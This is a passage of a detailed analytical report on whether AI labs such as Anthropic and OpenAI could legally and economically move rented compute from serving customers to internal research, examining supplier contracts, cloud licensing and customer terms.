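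These conditions save Anthropic from paying for data centres that never get built. They are little help to it in a withdrawal, because losing customers doesn't trigger them. The termination rights might be more useful, if Anthropic holds them.

The $213.8 billion group probably includes little or none of the SpaceXAI agreements, because Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of it by the end of September 2027. At the full rate, the SpaceXAI agreements would cost about $12 billion from June to September 2027, when either side could already have left both agreements. That is nearly three times what Anthropic expected to pay for the entire group over the whole year. Adding the $120.5 billion to the $213.8 billion, or subtracting one from the other, could easily give a misleading figure.

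The conditional commitments also make Anthropic's future supply less certain. Anthropic warned investors that some suppliers rely on borrowed money and might deliver late, deliver less or charge more if lenders reduce funding. Any of these would give Anthropic more reason to take machines from customers.

### What OpenAI has promised

Much less is public about OpenAI's contracts. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new compute purchases, which made it easier for OpenAI to buy elsewhere.

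OpenAI had already begun buying computing power from several cloud companies. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years. Amazon announced a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with OpenAI in November 2025, and the two companies added $100 billion over eight years in February 2026.

The cancellation terms of OpenAI's deals with Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon are undisclosed. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI must make up a shortfall in its spending, whether it can refuse capacity that arrives late, or whether either side can end a deal by giving notice, as SpaceX and Anthropic can with theirs. The headline sums could be minimum payments or the most that OpenAI expects to spend.

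In January 2026 Microsoft reported $625 billion of future commercial revenue under contract and attributed about 45 percent of it, or $281 billion, to OpenAI. Under accounting rules, a company generally can't include revenue that its customer could cancel without a substantial penalty, so most of OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft is probably firm. CoreWeave, which signed about $22.4 billion of contracts with OpenAI in 2025, describes its committed contracts as take-or-pay. OpenAI probably accepted minimum payments in at least some of its other contracts, but it may have negotiated more exit rights than Anthropic did.

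### What a minimum payment does to the choice

A lab with a minimum-spend commitment pays the same rent however it uses a machine, so moving the machine to research costs the lab the money that customers would have paid.

Suppose a lab rents a machine for c a year. Serving customers with it would bring in R after costs of the sale, such as reseller fees, and using it for research would be worth V to the lab. The lab's net gain depends on whether it can return the machine.

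| | Serve customers | Do research | Stop using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab can hand the machine back | R − c | V − c | 0 |
| Lab must pay regardless | R − c | V − c | −c |

The rent is the same in the first two columns, so research beats serving whenever V is greater than R, with or without a minimum payment. The commitment changes only the last column. If the lab can return the machine, research must be worth more than the rent to justify keeping it. If the lab must pay regardless, research worth more than nothing is better than leaving the machine idle.

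For example, suppose a lab rents a machine for $1 million a year and earns $5 million a year from customers using it. Research worth $3 million isn't a good enough reason to drop those customers under either kind of contract. If the customers leave and nobody replaces them, that research becomes the best use of the machine under both contracts. But if the research is worth only $400,000, a lab that can hand the machine back will do so, while a lab that can't will run the research and lose $600,000 instead of $1 million.

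Minimum payments make it cheaper for a lab to use machines for research after customers have left, but no cheaper to turn away a customer who pays well. This could matter a good deal to Anthropic, whose customers are often free to leave. Kahn reports that about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. In June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, compared with the $276.2 billion that Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft. If demand fell, Anthropic's researchers might get many more machines without the company deciding to withdraw capacity from customers.

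A lab can also rent another machine instead of taking one from a customer. In the example, renting costs $1 million and dropping the customers costs $5 million, so renting would be better even if short-term capacity cost three times as much. Taking machines from customers who pay well makes sense only if the lab can't get other machines soon enough, or if the available ones are extraordinarily expensive. Taking them from free users can make sense more often, because those users may bring in less than another machine would cost.

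Each supplier has its own minimum spend, which slightly limits how freely a lab can rearrange its work. Anthropic manages its computing power "as a single, fungible pool" across suppliers, according to its prospectus, as quoted by PPC Land. But if it moved so much work from Google's machines to Amazon's that it fell below the Google minimum, it would have to pay Google the difference. It could avoid this by using the Google machines for research that suits TPUs.

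The lab must also be able to pay the fixed bill. Anthropic told investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It could cover a small loss of sales from its cash, but a large loss would be harder to cover.

### Limits on what the machines may do

No publicly known clause reserves rented machines for customers or forbids using them for research. This is weak evidence that no such clause exists, because the contracts most likely to contain one aren't public.

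Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its prospectus. According to Rijo's list, they include a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but none of the cloud supply contracts. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, including prices and the revenue targets attached to some of Google's financing. SEC rules allow companies to redact information that they treat as confidential and consider immaterial to investors.

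Of the filed documents, the chip lease is the best place to look for a limit on use. Equipment leases often include rules about where the equipment may be kept, how the lessee must maintain it and what it may be used for. Those rules usually protect the equipment's value. Serving employees instead of customers doesn't by itself make a chip lose value faster, so a rule against research would need some other purpose.

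SpaceX's account of its May agreements, which Willison (2026) quotes, covers the price, the length and the right to cancel. It describes what Anthropic bought only as access to compute capacity, but such a short description could leave out a restriction.

Public announcements suggest that labs can use the capacity they rent for both training and serving customers. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the new capacity from its expanded agreement with Google and Broadcom would power its frontier models and help it meet customers' demand. Amazon described the machines in its first OpenAI deal as suitable both for serving ChatGPT and for training new models. Neither announcement is a contract, but it would be odd to advertise both uses if one were forbidden. Anthropic also already spends most of its compute budget on research, which would be hard to reconcile with a general ban on that use. The contracts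 could still contain less obvious restrictions, such as a minimum share for serving customers or a higher price for machines used in training.

Cloud companies restrict some uses in their standard terms. Google and Microsoft, for instance, require customers on standard terms to get approval before mining cryptocurrency on their machines. Standard terms are unlikely to forbid training AI models, because that is one of the main uses cloud companies advertise for their chips. But a lab spending tens of billions of dollars negotiates its own contract, which can be stricter or looser than the standard one.

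A cloud company that wanted to keep a lab's models on sale would have more reason to require this in its licence to sell them, such as Microsoft's licence for OpenAI's models, than in a contract for renting machines. If Google rents Anthropic a set number of chips, Google receives the same rent whether Anthropic uses them for research or to serve customers.

One known condition could still penalize a lab for withdrawing inference capacity. In April 2026 Broadcom disclosed that it would supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027. Anthropic's use of that capacity depends on its continued commercial performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027*. The condition doesn't prevent Anthropic from using the chips for research, but if Anthropic gave up too many sales, it might lose access to some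 of the chips.

Anthropic could lose more computing power than it freed by dropping every customer. If serving customers takes 27 percent of the 5 to 6 gigawatts that forecasters expect it to have by the end of 2026, dropping them all would free at most about 1.6 gigawatts. More than twice that much capacity depends on commercial performance. The risk depends on what "commercial performance" means in the contract. It might mean only that Anthropic keeps paying its bills, or it might include a revenue target. Anthropic could probably move some machines from free users to research and still meet either condition, but it would miss a revenue target almost at once if it dropped every customer.

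## Can a cloud company take capacity back, or keep serving against a lab's wishes?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft want AI chips for their own use as well as to rent to labs. They build their own AI products and sell models made by other companies. If a lab stops serving customers, a cloud company might therefore keep selling the lab's model. Or the company might want the machines at the same time as the lab's researchers do.

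### Who runs the model on each cloud

If a cloud company supplies the machines and also operates the model, the most a lab can do is stop supplying the model. The cloud company keeps the machines and can give them to someone else. But the arrangements differ between clouds, and even between labs on the same cloud.

Microsoft offers Claude through Foundry, its service for building AI applications, but Anthropic operates the model. Customers can choose to have Anthropic run it on Azure's machines or on Anthropic's own infrastructure, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that the charges appear on the customer's Azure bill, though Anthropic remains the seller. Microsoft also names Anthropic as the provider of the service-level agreement, so a customer whose service fails would presumably look to Anthropic for any credit.

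Foundry is therefore an exception to the usual pattern, in which the cloud company decides what runs. Anthropic can presumably stop serving Foundry customers without Microsoft's help. If it serves them on its own infrastructure, it can then give the machines to its researchers. If it serves them on Azure's machines, it can do this only if it rents the machines for any purpose, rather than just for Foundry. Anthropic might well want them, since they include Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to a customer quoted in Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*.

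Claude seems to work differently on Amazon Bedrock and Google's equivalent, Vertex AI. The evidence is second-hand, from a customer who wanted Claude to run on Azure's European machines. In *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Sondre (2026) wrote that Bedrock and Vertex AI already ran Claude on Amazon's and Google's own machines. The post quotes a promise in Anthropic's documentation that the company receives no conversation data from either service. If this is right, Amazon and Google probably operate the model as well as the machines.

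| Service | Whose machines | Who operates the model | What the lab could probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Foundry, on Anthropic's infrastructure | Machines Anthropic rents or leases | Anthropic | Stop serving and reassign the machines |
| Claude in Foundry, on Azure | Microsoft's | Anthropic | Stop serving; reassign the machines only if its contract allows other uses |
| Claude on Bedrock or Vertex AI | Amazon's or Google's | Probably the cloud company | Stop supplying the model, if its licence allows |
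| OpenAI's models, sold by Microsoft | Microsoft's | Microsoft | Perhaps withhold new models |

Suppose Anthropic told Amazon to stop selling Claude on Bedrock, and its licence allowed this. Amazon would then use those machines for something else, perhaps a rival's model. Anthropic would stop paying for that compute but wouldn't get the machines. To use them for research, it would have to rent them from Amazon as dedicated capacity, and other companies might want them too.

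A lab could also make a withdrawal easier by closing its own service and sending the customers to a cloud company that runs and sells the same model. The customers would keep their access, and the lab would get its own machines back. This could work quite well for Anthropic, which would keep the revenue minus the compute bill and the cloud company's cut. OpenAI would earn nothing from customers it sent to Microsoft, the same as if it had dropped them.

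The cloud company can take the customers only if it has enough spare machines. If it has to free up machines by renting fewer to the lab in future, the lab gains little.

### What Microsoft can keep selling

OpenAI has much less control over Microsoft's service than Anthropic does. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines, for Azure customers and in its Copilot assistants, under a multi-year licence.

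Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) announced new terms for their partnership in April 2026:

- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI can serve all its products to customers on any cloud.
- Azure gets OpenAI's products before other clouds do, except where Microsoft is unable to provide what a product needs and decides not to.
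- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, while Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its own.

Before this, Microsoft was the only cloud company that could offer OpenAI's API, which developers use to build the models into their own software. OpenAI had been paying Microsoft 20 percent of its sales, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), and the percentage hasn't changed.

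If OpenAI closed ChatGPT and its API to free machines for research, none of the announced terms would make Microsoft stop selling as well. Microsoft could probably keep running the OpenAI models it already had until the end of 2032. It would need the models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and the code that runs them. It already had rights to both under the agreement OpenAI (2025) announced the previous October.

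If OpenAI withdrew a model only to free up machines, Microsoft's continued sales would do it little harm and might reduce customer complaints. Those sales would be a problem if OpenAI had decided the model was too dangerous to sell, because customers could still use it. The full contract may let OpenAI recall a dangerous model, but the announcement mentions no such right.

Microsoft would have good reasons to keep serving OpenAI's models. By July 2026 it had 30 million paid business users of Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), and its assistants rely heavily on those models. But Microsoft would be selling models released before the withdrawal, while OpenAI's researchers worked with better ones. The April announcement leaves open whether the licence covers models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. If it does, OpenAI couldn't keep its best model from Microsoft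 just by declining to sell it.

OpenAI's promise to ship first on Azure is a weaker constraint. It seems to govern the order of product releases, so OpenAI could presumably satisfy it by releasing nothing. The promise would matter if OpenAI wanted to use fewer machines by offering a new model only to a few customers on another cloud, because it would have to release the model on Azure first.

The April terms also removed a possible way out of OpenAI's commitments to Microsoft. Microsoft's exclusive access to OpenAI's technology used to last only until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined point at which AI can do most of what people can. According to Foley's *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026), the new terms drop that condition, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 whatever its technology can do. This matters because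 a lab would have the strongest reason to withdraw capacity when its AI could do most of its research. Under the old terms, reaching that point might have loosened OpenAI's ties to Microsoft, but those ties now last until fixed dates.

Microsoft receives a share of OpenAI's sales, so it would lose money if OpenAI sold less. At 20 percent, every $10 billion of sales that OpenAI gave up would cost Microsoft $2 billion, unless OpenAI's payments had already reached the cap. The announced terms don't include a minimum payment, so Microsoft apparently couldn't claim a share of sales that OpenAI never made. It could still separately claim whatever OpenAI had promised to spend on Azure.

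OpenAI has since taken on other distributors. In a February deal, Amazon became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents, Foley writes. In the same deal, OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. In April, Amazon's chief executive said OpenAI's models would reach Bedrock within weeks. It isn't public how long OpenAI must keep supplying its models to Amazon. More distributors make it easier for OpenAI to send its customers elsewhere, but each new contract may contain a promise that makes it harder to stop supplying its models.

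### How hyperscalers divide scarce chips

Anthropic's prospectus warns that suppliers might put their own compute needs first. According to Forlini, it also says that suppliers may learn about Anthropic's business and compute needs and use this to compete with it. A supplier might notice early that Anthropic was withdrawing inference capacity, for instance if Anthropic suddenly asked to swap chips suited to serving for chips suited to training.

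Microsoft and Google have both told investors that they put some of their own needs ahead of cloud sales.

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in January that new GPUs go first to meet growing use of the company's own Copilot products, then to research and product development, and that Azure gets the remainder (Microsoft, 2026). Azure's revenue had grown 39 percent over the year. Hood said it would have grown by "over 40" percent if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters.

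The sacrifice may be larger than it sounds, because "over 40" could mean 41 or 50, and Hood did not say how many GPUs Microsoft kept. By July the company had doubled its total capacity in two years, but it did not update the split between its own products and its largest customers, according to Directions on Microsoft.

Microsoft probably takes its existing contracts into account when it decides what remainder goes to Azure. On the same call, Hood said that some of its largest customers' contracts cover the GPUs' entire useful life. A lab with a contract like that has a much stronger claim to capacity than a company that rents by the hour. Microsoft's priorities matter more for capacity it hasn't yet promised to anyone.

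In October Microsoft still had more demand than it could meet. According to the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), it treats its machines as one pool and moves them to wherever they are worth most. It also said it had freed capacity without taking it from anyone, by making its GPUs more efficient, and had given some of that capacity to Foundry customers. Throughput for Copilot work rose by more than 50 percent in one quarter. A lab that raised its own serving throughput by 50 percent could do the same work with two-thirds as many machines, freeing a third of its serving machines without dropping any customers.

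Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that having four customers who buy a lot of capacity was "not a business as far as I'm concerned". He said Microsoft would sell them more if the price was right, and would otherwise wait and build up a broader set of customers. He may partly have been bargaining in public. By one analyst's figure on the call, OpenAI accounted for 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue that quarter, or about $10 billion.

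Google has said more in public about how it allocates capacity. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked chief executive Sundar Pichai how he decides who gets scarce capacity. He said he starts with what Google DeepMind needs to develop frontier models, and that Google then makes long-range plans for Search, YouTube and its cloud business. He added that cloud revenue "would have been higher" if Google had been able to meet demand.

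He gave a similar answer in July, saying that the first priority for TPUs is what Google needs to compete at the frontier (Haranas, 2026, *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*). Even in the cloud business, Google was using its TPUs and GPUs mainly to run its own models for customers. It was meeting some of the demand for bare computing power by putting TPUs in other companies' data centres.

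By October, Pichai was calling this "forgoing short-term revenues", according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). He gave no figure for the revenue or for DeepMind's share of the machines. But cloud revenue had grown 82 percent in the year to the second quarter, so the business was growing quickly despite whatever Google was giving up.

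This is good evidence that hyperscalers favour themselves when they allocate new chips, but it gives little reason to think they would seize chips that a lab has already rented. Neither company described doing that. Pichai said that the cloud business's plans include existing commitments, and that a new customer looking for capacity in 2027 would find it "incredibly difficult" to get any.

A lab is therefore more likely to suffer when it needs to expand or renew a contract. Its supplier could refuse to expand the contract, charge more to renew it, or let it expire. SpaceX has even more power over Anthropic because it can end their agreements on 90 days' notice from early 2027. A cloud company that runs the service itself can also shift machines from one lab's model to another's, as far as its promises to customers and to the lab permit.

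A lab that expects its supplier to refuse to provide more machines next year has a stronger reason to withdraw some of its current machines from serving customers this year. If several labs concluded at once that research was worth more than sales, their suppliers would probably conclude the same about their own research. Labs would then find it hardest to rent extra capacity when it was most useful.

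Google, for example, could survive losing Anthropic's payments if it broke their contract outright. Anthropic has promised Google an average of about $16.5 billion a year, less than a tenth of the $174.4 billion in cash that Alphabet's operations generated in the year to March 2026. If Google committed a serious breach and failed to fix it, Anthropic could stop paying. Google might also have to pay damages, or a court might order it to keep supplying the machines.

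Google would worry more about losing its other customers' trust. Google Cloud had $514 billion of contracted future sales by the middle of 2026, and much of that depends on customers believing that Google will deliver. Taking back one lab's machines therefore seems likely to lose Google more than it would gain, although a company that expected an intelligence explosion within months might not care much about contracts for 2030.

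### Google as lab and landlord

Google doesn't need anyone's permission to stop serving Gemini on its own machines. It developed the model, owns the chips and runs the cloud service, so no licence between a lab and a cloud company requires it to keep selling the model. If Pichai decided to move machines from serving Gemini to DeepMind's research, the contracts limiting him would mainly be those with Gemini's customers.

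Many Gemini users pay Google nothing. Google also puts AI-written answers at the top of search results, and it could shorten them or show fewer without asking an outside company. According to Alphabet, by April 2026 Google had cut the cost of these answers by more than 30 percent since moving them to Gemini 3. If the compute fell by the same proportion, Google could run the same number of answers on about 70 percent of the machines.

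Cutting them back further could also reduce Google's advertising revenue, including revenue from people who have never opened the Gemini app. Search and related advertising brought in $60.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Google credits its AI answers with increasing the number of searches, and it uses Gemini to match advertisements to what people are looking for. A smaller lab that drops its free users loses little revenue, at least at first.

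Google's newest chips might also slow a shift of capacity from Gemini's users to DeepMind's researchers. Google makes its eighth-generation TPUs in two versions, one for training models and one for running them. DeepMind could run research agents on the second kind, but probably couldn't train a large new model on it as efficiently. Machines taken from Gemini's users might therefore not suit researchers who mainly wanted more training capacity.

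Google's contracts to rent capacity to others limit it most. In April Alphabet reported $462 billion of contracted future cloud sales and expected to bring in just over half of it within two years. That comes to about $29 billion a quarter, compared with Google Cloud's first-quarter sales of $20 billion, so the cloud business had to grow by nearly half just to deliver what customers had already signed up for. The total includes software and sales of TPU hardware, so not all of it is a claim on Google's own machines. Still, these commitments leave less capacity for DeepMind than Google's size suggests.

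These contracts are also long. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said in September that most of the value of its infrastructure contracts is in five-year commitments (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud CEO*). Customers who have committed to pay for five years presumably expect Google to supply them for that long.

Some of those customers are DeepMind's rivals. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about $4.1 billion a quarter, which would be 13 percent of Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue of $30.7 billion. OpenAI also agreed in 2025 to run some of its services on Google's cloud, according to Foley. So Google might want to move machines to DeepMind when it has committed many of them to DeepMind's rivals. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, because taking its machines would help DeepMind and hurt a competitor. But Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it would reduce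 the value of its own investment.

Google can favour DeepMind without breaking any of these contracts if it plans early enough to set aside chips for DeepMind before selling the rest. Pichai said in October that Google's compute supply that year reflected choices he had made in 2024, and that the company plans two to three years ahead. If Google finds out too late that DeepMind needs more, it can take machines from its own products, rent some elsewhere, or buy capacity back from customers willing to sell. It has already leased short-term capacity from others to help some of its cloud customers.

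Google has also begun selling complete TPU systems to selected customers, who install them in their own data centres. Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* that these sales were "a meaningful contributor" to cloud revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026. Google can still give DeepMind a machine that now serves Gemini, but to recover a TPU system it has sold to a bank or a rival lab, it would have to persuade the buyer to sell it back.

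## What have customers been promised?

Most of a lab's customers have a contract that lets them use its service but doesn't entitle them to any particular amount of it. A lab can therefore take a lot of capacity away from them without breaking a promise. The customers with stronger claims are mostly large businesses, and their contracts are often private.

### Promising to spend and promising to supply

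Reports of large AI contracts often give only the amount the customer has promised to spend. In January 2026, the business software company ServiceNow signed a three-year deal with OpenAI that reportedly includes a revenue commitment from ServiceNow (SiliconANGLE, *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents*, 2026). The companies didn't disclose the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI promised a set amount of processing in return.

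Suppose an insurer promises to spend $12 million with a lab over a year in exchange for a discount. The contract lets the lab set the insurer's rate limit, and in June the lab halves it. The insurer now processes claims more slowly at busy times, but the lab hasn't broken the contract and the insurer still owes the $12 million. If the insurer had instead reserved $23 worth of processing for every minute of the year, which costs about the same, the lab would break the contract the first time it refused a request within the reserved amount.

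### Free users and subscribers

Free users have the weakest claim, since they have paid nothing. OpenAI's consumer terms don't guarantee advance notice before the company suspends or closes an account, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms.

Subscribers pay a fixed price for an allowance. Sacra reports that Anthropic charges $20 a month for its Pro plan and $100 or $200 for its Max plans, which have larger allowances. Subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 21 percent of Anthropic's revenue. A lab could shrink the allowance on every plan and still give Max subscribers more than Pro subscribers. It could also stop renewing subscriptions and let them run out, which would take a month for most plans and up to a year for those billed annually.

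Consumers also tend to lose old models first. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but business and education customers could still use it in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks) until 3 April. Developers could still use it through the API after that.

### Developers who pay as they go

Kahn reports that businesses that pay by usage, which brought in about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, can often cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's standard terms bind the company to its customers almost as loosely.

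Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers get the service "as available", and Anthropic can end a customer's contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. It must also give 30 days' notice before changing its prices or the terms. The terms set no notice period for lowering a rate limit. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes the limits as "maximum allowed usage, not guaranteed minimums", and Anthropic's *Service tiers* offers ordinary requests only "best-effort availability".

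A high rate limit can therefore overstate how much a customer may use. Each minute, a customer on Scale, Anthropic's highest standard tier, can send Claude Fable 5.1 up to 4 million new input tokens and receive up to 800,000 output tokens. At the prices Sacra gives, that would cost $80 a minute. But Anthropic also caps spending on this tier at $200,000 a month, which a customer running at the full rate would reach in less than two days. The customer could ask for a higher cap, but the published terms don't oblige Anthropic to agree.

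Anthropic already uses rate limits to ration some models more tightly than others. Depending on their tier, customers can send Fable only 25 to 40 percent as many tokens per minute as they can send the cheaper Opus 5.5. The same limits apply on Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs on Amazon's cloud. AWS refers customers to Anthropic's list of limits, which Anthropic updates when they change.

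#### When Anthropic can suspend a customer

Anthropic can suspend service without waiting 30 days in some circumstances, including an attack on the service, a customer breaking the rules, and "a material increase in the cost of providing the Services". Anthropic might be able to rely on the cost clause if its chips became much more expensive to rent. That would be harder if it simply wanted the chips for research, because serving the customer would cost as much as before.

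Anthropic can also suspend customers if a vendor cuts off something Anthropic needs to serve them. If SpaceX ended its agreements with Anthropic, for example, Anthropic might be able to suspend some customers immediately. But those customers could object that Anthropic routinely moves work between suppliers.

According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who violate its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. If these customers used compute in proportion to what they paid, and serving models takes 27 percent of Anthropic's compute, suspending all of them would free less than 2 percent of Anthropic's compute.

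#### OpenAI's firmer promise

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement limited when OpenAI could drop a business customer. OpenAI promised to "deliver the Services to Customer for the Services Term". It could normally end the contract early only if the customer broke it and didn't fix the problem within 30 days, went out of business or became insolvent. It could suspend service to obey the law, deal with a violation or handle a security emergency. None of these grounds covered taking machines back for research.

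OpenAI has since updated this agreement, so some details may have changed. The version that took effect in January 2026 covers the API and ChatGPT's business products but generally excludes consumers, according to ConductAtlas's copy. In the 2025 version, an order form set the length of the term. It is less clear how long OpenAI had to keep serving a developer who signed up online and bought credits.

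Even the firmer promise was only to provide a service, with no minimum amount. OpenAI could change its prices after 14 days. It could also change the service, but had to notify the customer if a change materially reduced what the service could do. The customer then had five business days to decide whether to leave, and had to give 30 days' notice. The right to leave protects a customer from being stuck with a bad service, but a lab that wants to free machines might be happy for customers to leave.

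A customer might also argue that a severe cut in its rate limit broke OpenAI's promise that its services would match their documentation in all important respects. This argument would be weak if the documentation said that OpenAI could change rate limits.

### Businesses with a minimum spend

Rijo reports that more than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic over $1 million in the twelve months to the end of September 2026, and about 250 of them brought in over $10 million. The five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue, or roughly $8 billion, in the first nine months of the year. Customers that large can bargain for better terms than those on Anthropic's website.

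Anthropic has been encouraging businesses to sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts that commit them to a minimum spend in exchange for cheaper tokens. A minimum spend doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to process requests at any particular rate, though the same contract may include such a promise. According to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, customers who want custom limits or committed capacity have to contact the sales team. The terms they agree to aren't public.

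It also isn't public whether "non-cancellable" binds Anthropic as well as the customer. Under the standard terms either side can leave, so a non-cancellable contract must at least remove the customer's right to leave. A large customer would be unwise to give up that right while Anthropic kept its 30-day exit. The customer would probably ask for a promise in return, but the standard terms don't require one.

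Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer couldn't cancel its minimum commitment, and any unpaid part became due immediately if the contract ended, unless the customer ended it for cause. If OpenAI seriously breached the contract and didn't fix the breach within 30 days, the customer could leave without paying the rest. The customer could also leave if OpenAI made the service worse, but it is less clear what the customer then owed, because the agreement didn't specify whether this counted as ending the contract for cause.

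### Buyers of reserved throughput

Reserved throughput limits withdrawal more directly, because the lab has promised to process a certain amount whenever the customer needs it.

OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* offers large businesses capacity on top of their ordinary rate limits, "available even during periods of peak demand". The customer reserves a dollar amount of usage per minute for one model. If it reserves $2 a minute and uses $2.75 worth in one minute, the reservation covers the first $2 and the customer pays the ordinary price for the other 75 cents. Using the full $2 every minute for 30 days would total $86,400 at list prices.

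OpenAI must be able to provide that $2 of processing in any minute, even if the customer uses it only on weekday mornings. It could run other work on the machines overnight, including research, if it could stop that work quickly enough. Reserved capacity is therefore partly available for research, but probably not for a training run that needs the same machines for weeks.

Because OpenAI measures the reservation in dollars at list prices, the amount of processing it owes depends on the price. If OpenAI doubled a model's list price, a reservation of $2 a minute would cover half as many tokens. Reservation contracts may fix the price, which would prevent this, but OpenAI's public description of the product doesn't make clear whether they do.

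OpenAI introduced a longer commitment, Guaranteed Capacity, in May 2026. Customers can secure compute for one, two or three years, with bigger discounts for longer terms, according to Quartz (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI will now let your company pay to ensure 'guaranteed capacity'* describes this as dedicated compute and notes that it makes OpenAI's revenue more predictable. A three-year contract signed in mid-2026 would run until mid-2029. If OpenAI sold many of these contracts, it could have much less capacity to move to research when its AI systems were good enough to use it. Neither the amount sold nor the conditions under which OpenAI may end a contract early are public.

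Anthropic has stopped selling its own version, Priority Tier. Customers could reserve input and output tokens per minute on a specific model version for 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. Anthropic put their requests ahead of everyone else's and aimed for 99.5 percent uptime. Existing commitments continue, but they don't cover newer models such as Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Since no commitment lasts more than a year, they will all expire soon unless Anthropic renews them privately. Anthropic may have replaced them with the committed capacity its sales team sells, so the end of Priority Tier doesn't show that it has promised customers less capacity.

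### Governments

Government agencies making an ordinary purchase seem to get much the same promise as businesses. Carahsoft, which resells software to US government agencies, publishes a version of OpenAI's services agreement that also commits OpenAI to deliver its services for a set term. In 2024 OpenAI had a separate enterprise agreement for agencies buying through the GSA Schedule, a US government purchasing programme.

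Government agencies with special needs can negotiate their own contracts. The terms of the largest contracts, especially for military and intelligence work, generally aren't public. Some may reserve capacity or require the lab to keep serving the agency during an emergency, so outsiders can't reliably rank governments against businesses that buy reserved throughput.

### Notice before a model retires

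Labs also promise to warn customers before they retire a model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a minimum notice period of six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as versions tuned for coding. OpenAI can move faster if safety or compliance requires it. A lab with these terms could therefore withdraw a model sooner if it thought the model was dangerous than if it only wanted to free up the machines.

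Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Its six most recent announcements, from December 2025 to November 2026, gave between 60 and 62 days. An older version of the policy, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations*, promised at least six months' notice for all but the oldest models and gave each new model a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year away. Anthropic now lists a "tentative retirement date" instead, which for Fable 5.2 is no sooner than 9 November 2027.

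The change also affected models already on sale. Developers who adopted the first Claude Sonnet 3.5 while the six-month promise was in force received 76 days' notice. A published notice period is therefore weaker evidence of what a lab will do next year than the same period in a signed contract.

Microsoft now sets a retirement date for the OpenAI models it sells on Azure 18 months after their general release, though after 12 months only existing customers can use them. It can still retire a model early for security or compliance reasons. Under an earlier policy, Microsoft promised not to retire these models for at least 365 days and gave at least 60 days' notice.

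Amazon and Google also set their own retirement dates for the versions of Claude they operate. According to Anthropic's policy, Amazon operates Bedrock and Google operates one of the Claude services on Google Cloud. But Anthropic runs a second Claude service on Google Cloud, as well as Claude Platform on AWS. It may therefore control more of the capacity behind its Amazon and Google sales than it would if the cloud companies operated all of these services.

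Anthropic says it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases", so it already uses retirement to reassign machines. But retiring a model frees few machines for research if all its users move to a replacement that needs as many. A lab can also keep its promise to offer a model while running it on far fewer machines, because the promise doesn't include a minimum rate.

Anthropic's right to end a contract on 30 days' notice also weakens its commitment to give 60 days' notice before retiring a model. A customer whose contract ended after 30 days would lose access even if Anthropic kept the model running for others. Anthropic's commercial terms don't list the retirement policy among the documents that make up the contract. Customers could still argue that they relied on the policy, but they would have a harder case than if the contract itself promised 60 days.

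### What contracted future revenue measures

By the end of September 2026, Anthropic's customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future purchases, up from $10.8 billion in June. Accountants call this figure remaining performance obligations. It measures contracted revenue that Anthropic hasn't yet recorded, not the capacity it owes.

The figure combines deferred revenue with revenue still to come under non-cancellable contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). Deferred revenue is usually money a company has received for services it hasn't yet provided.

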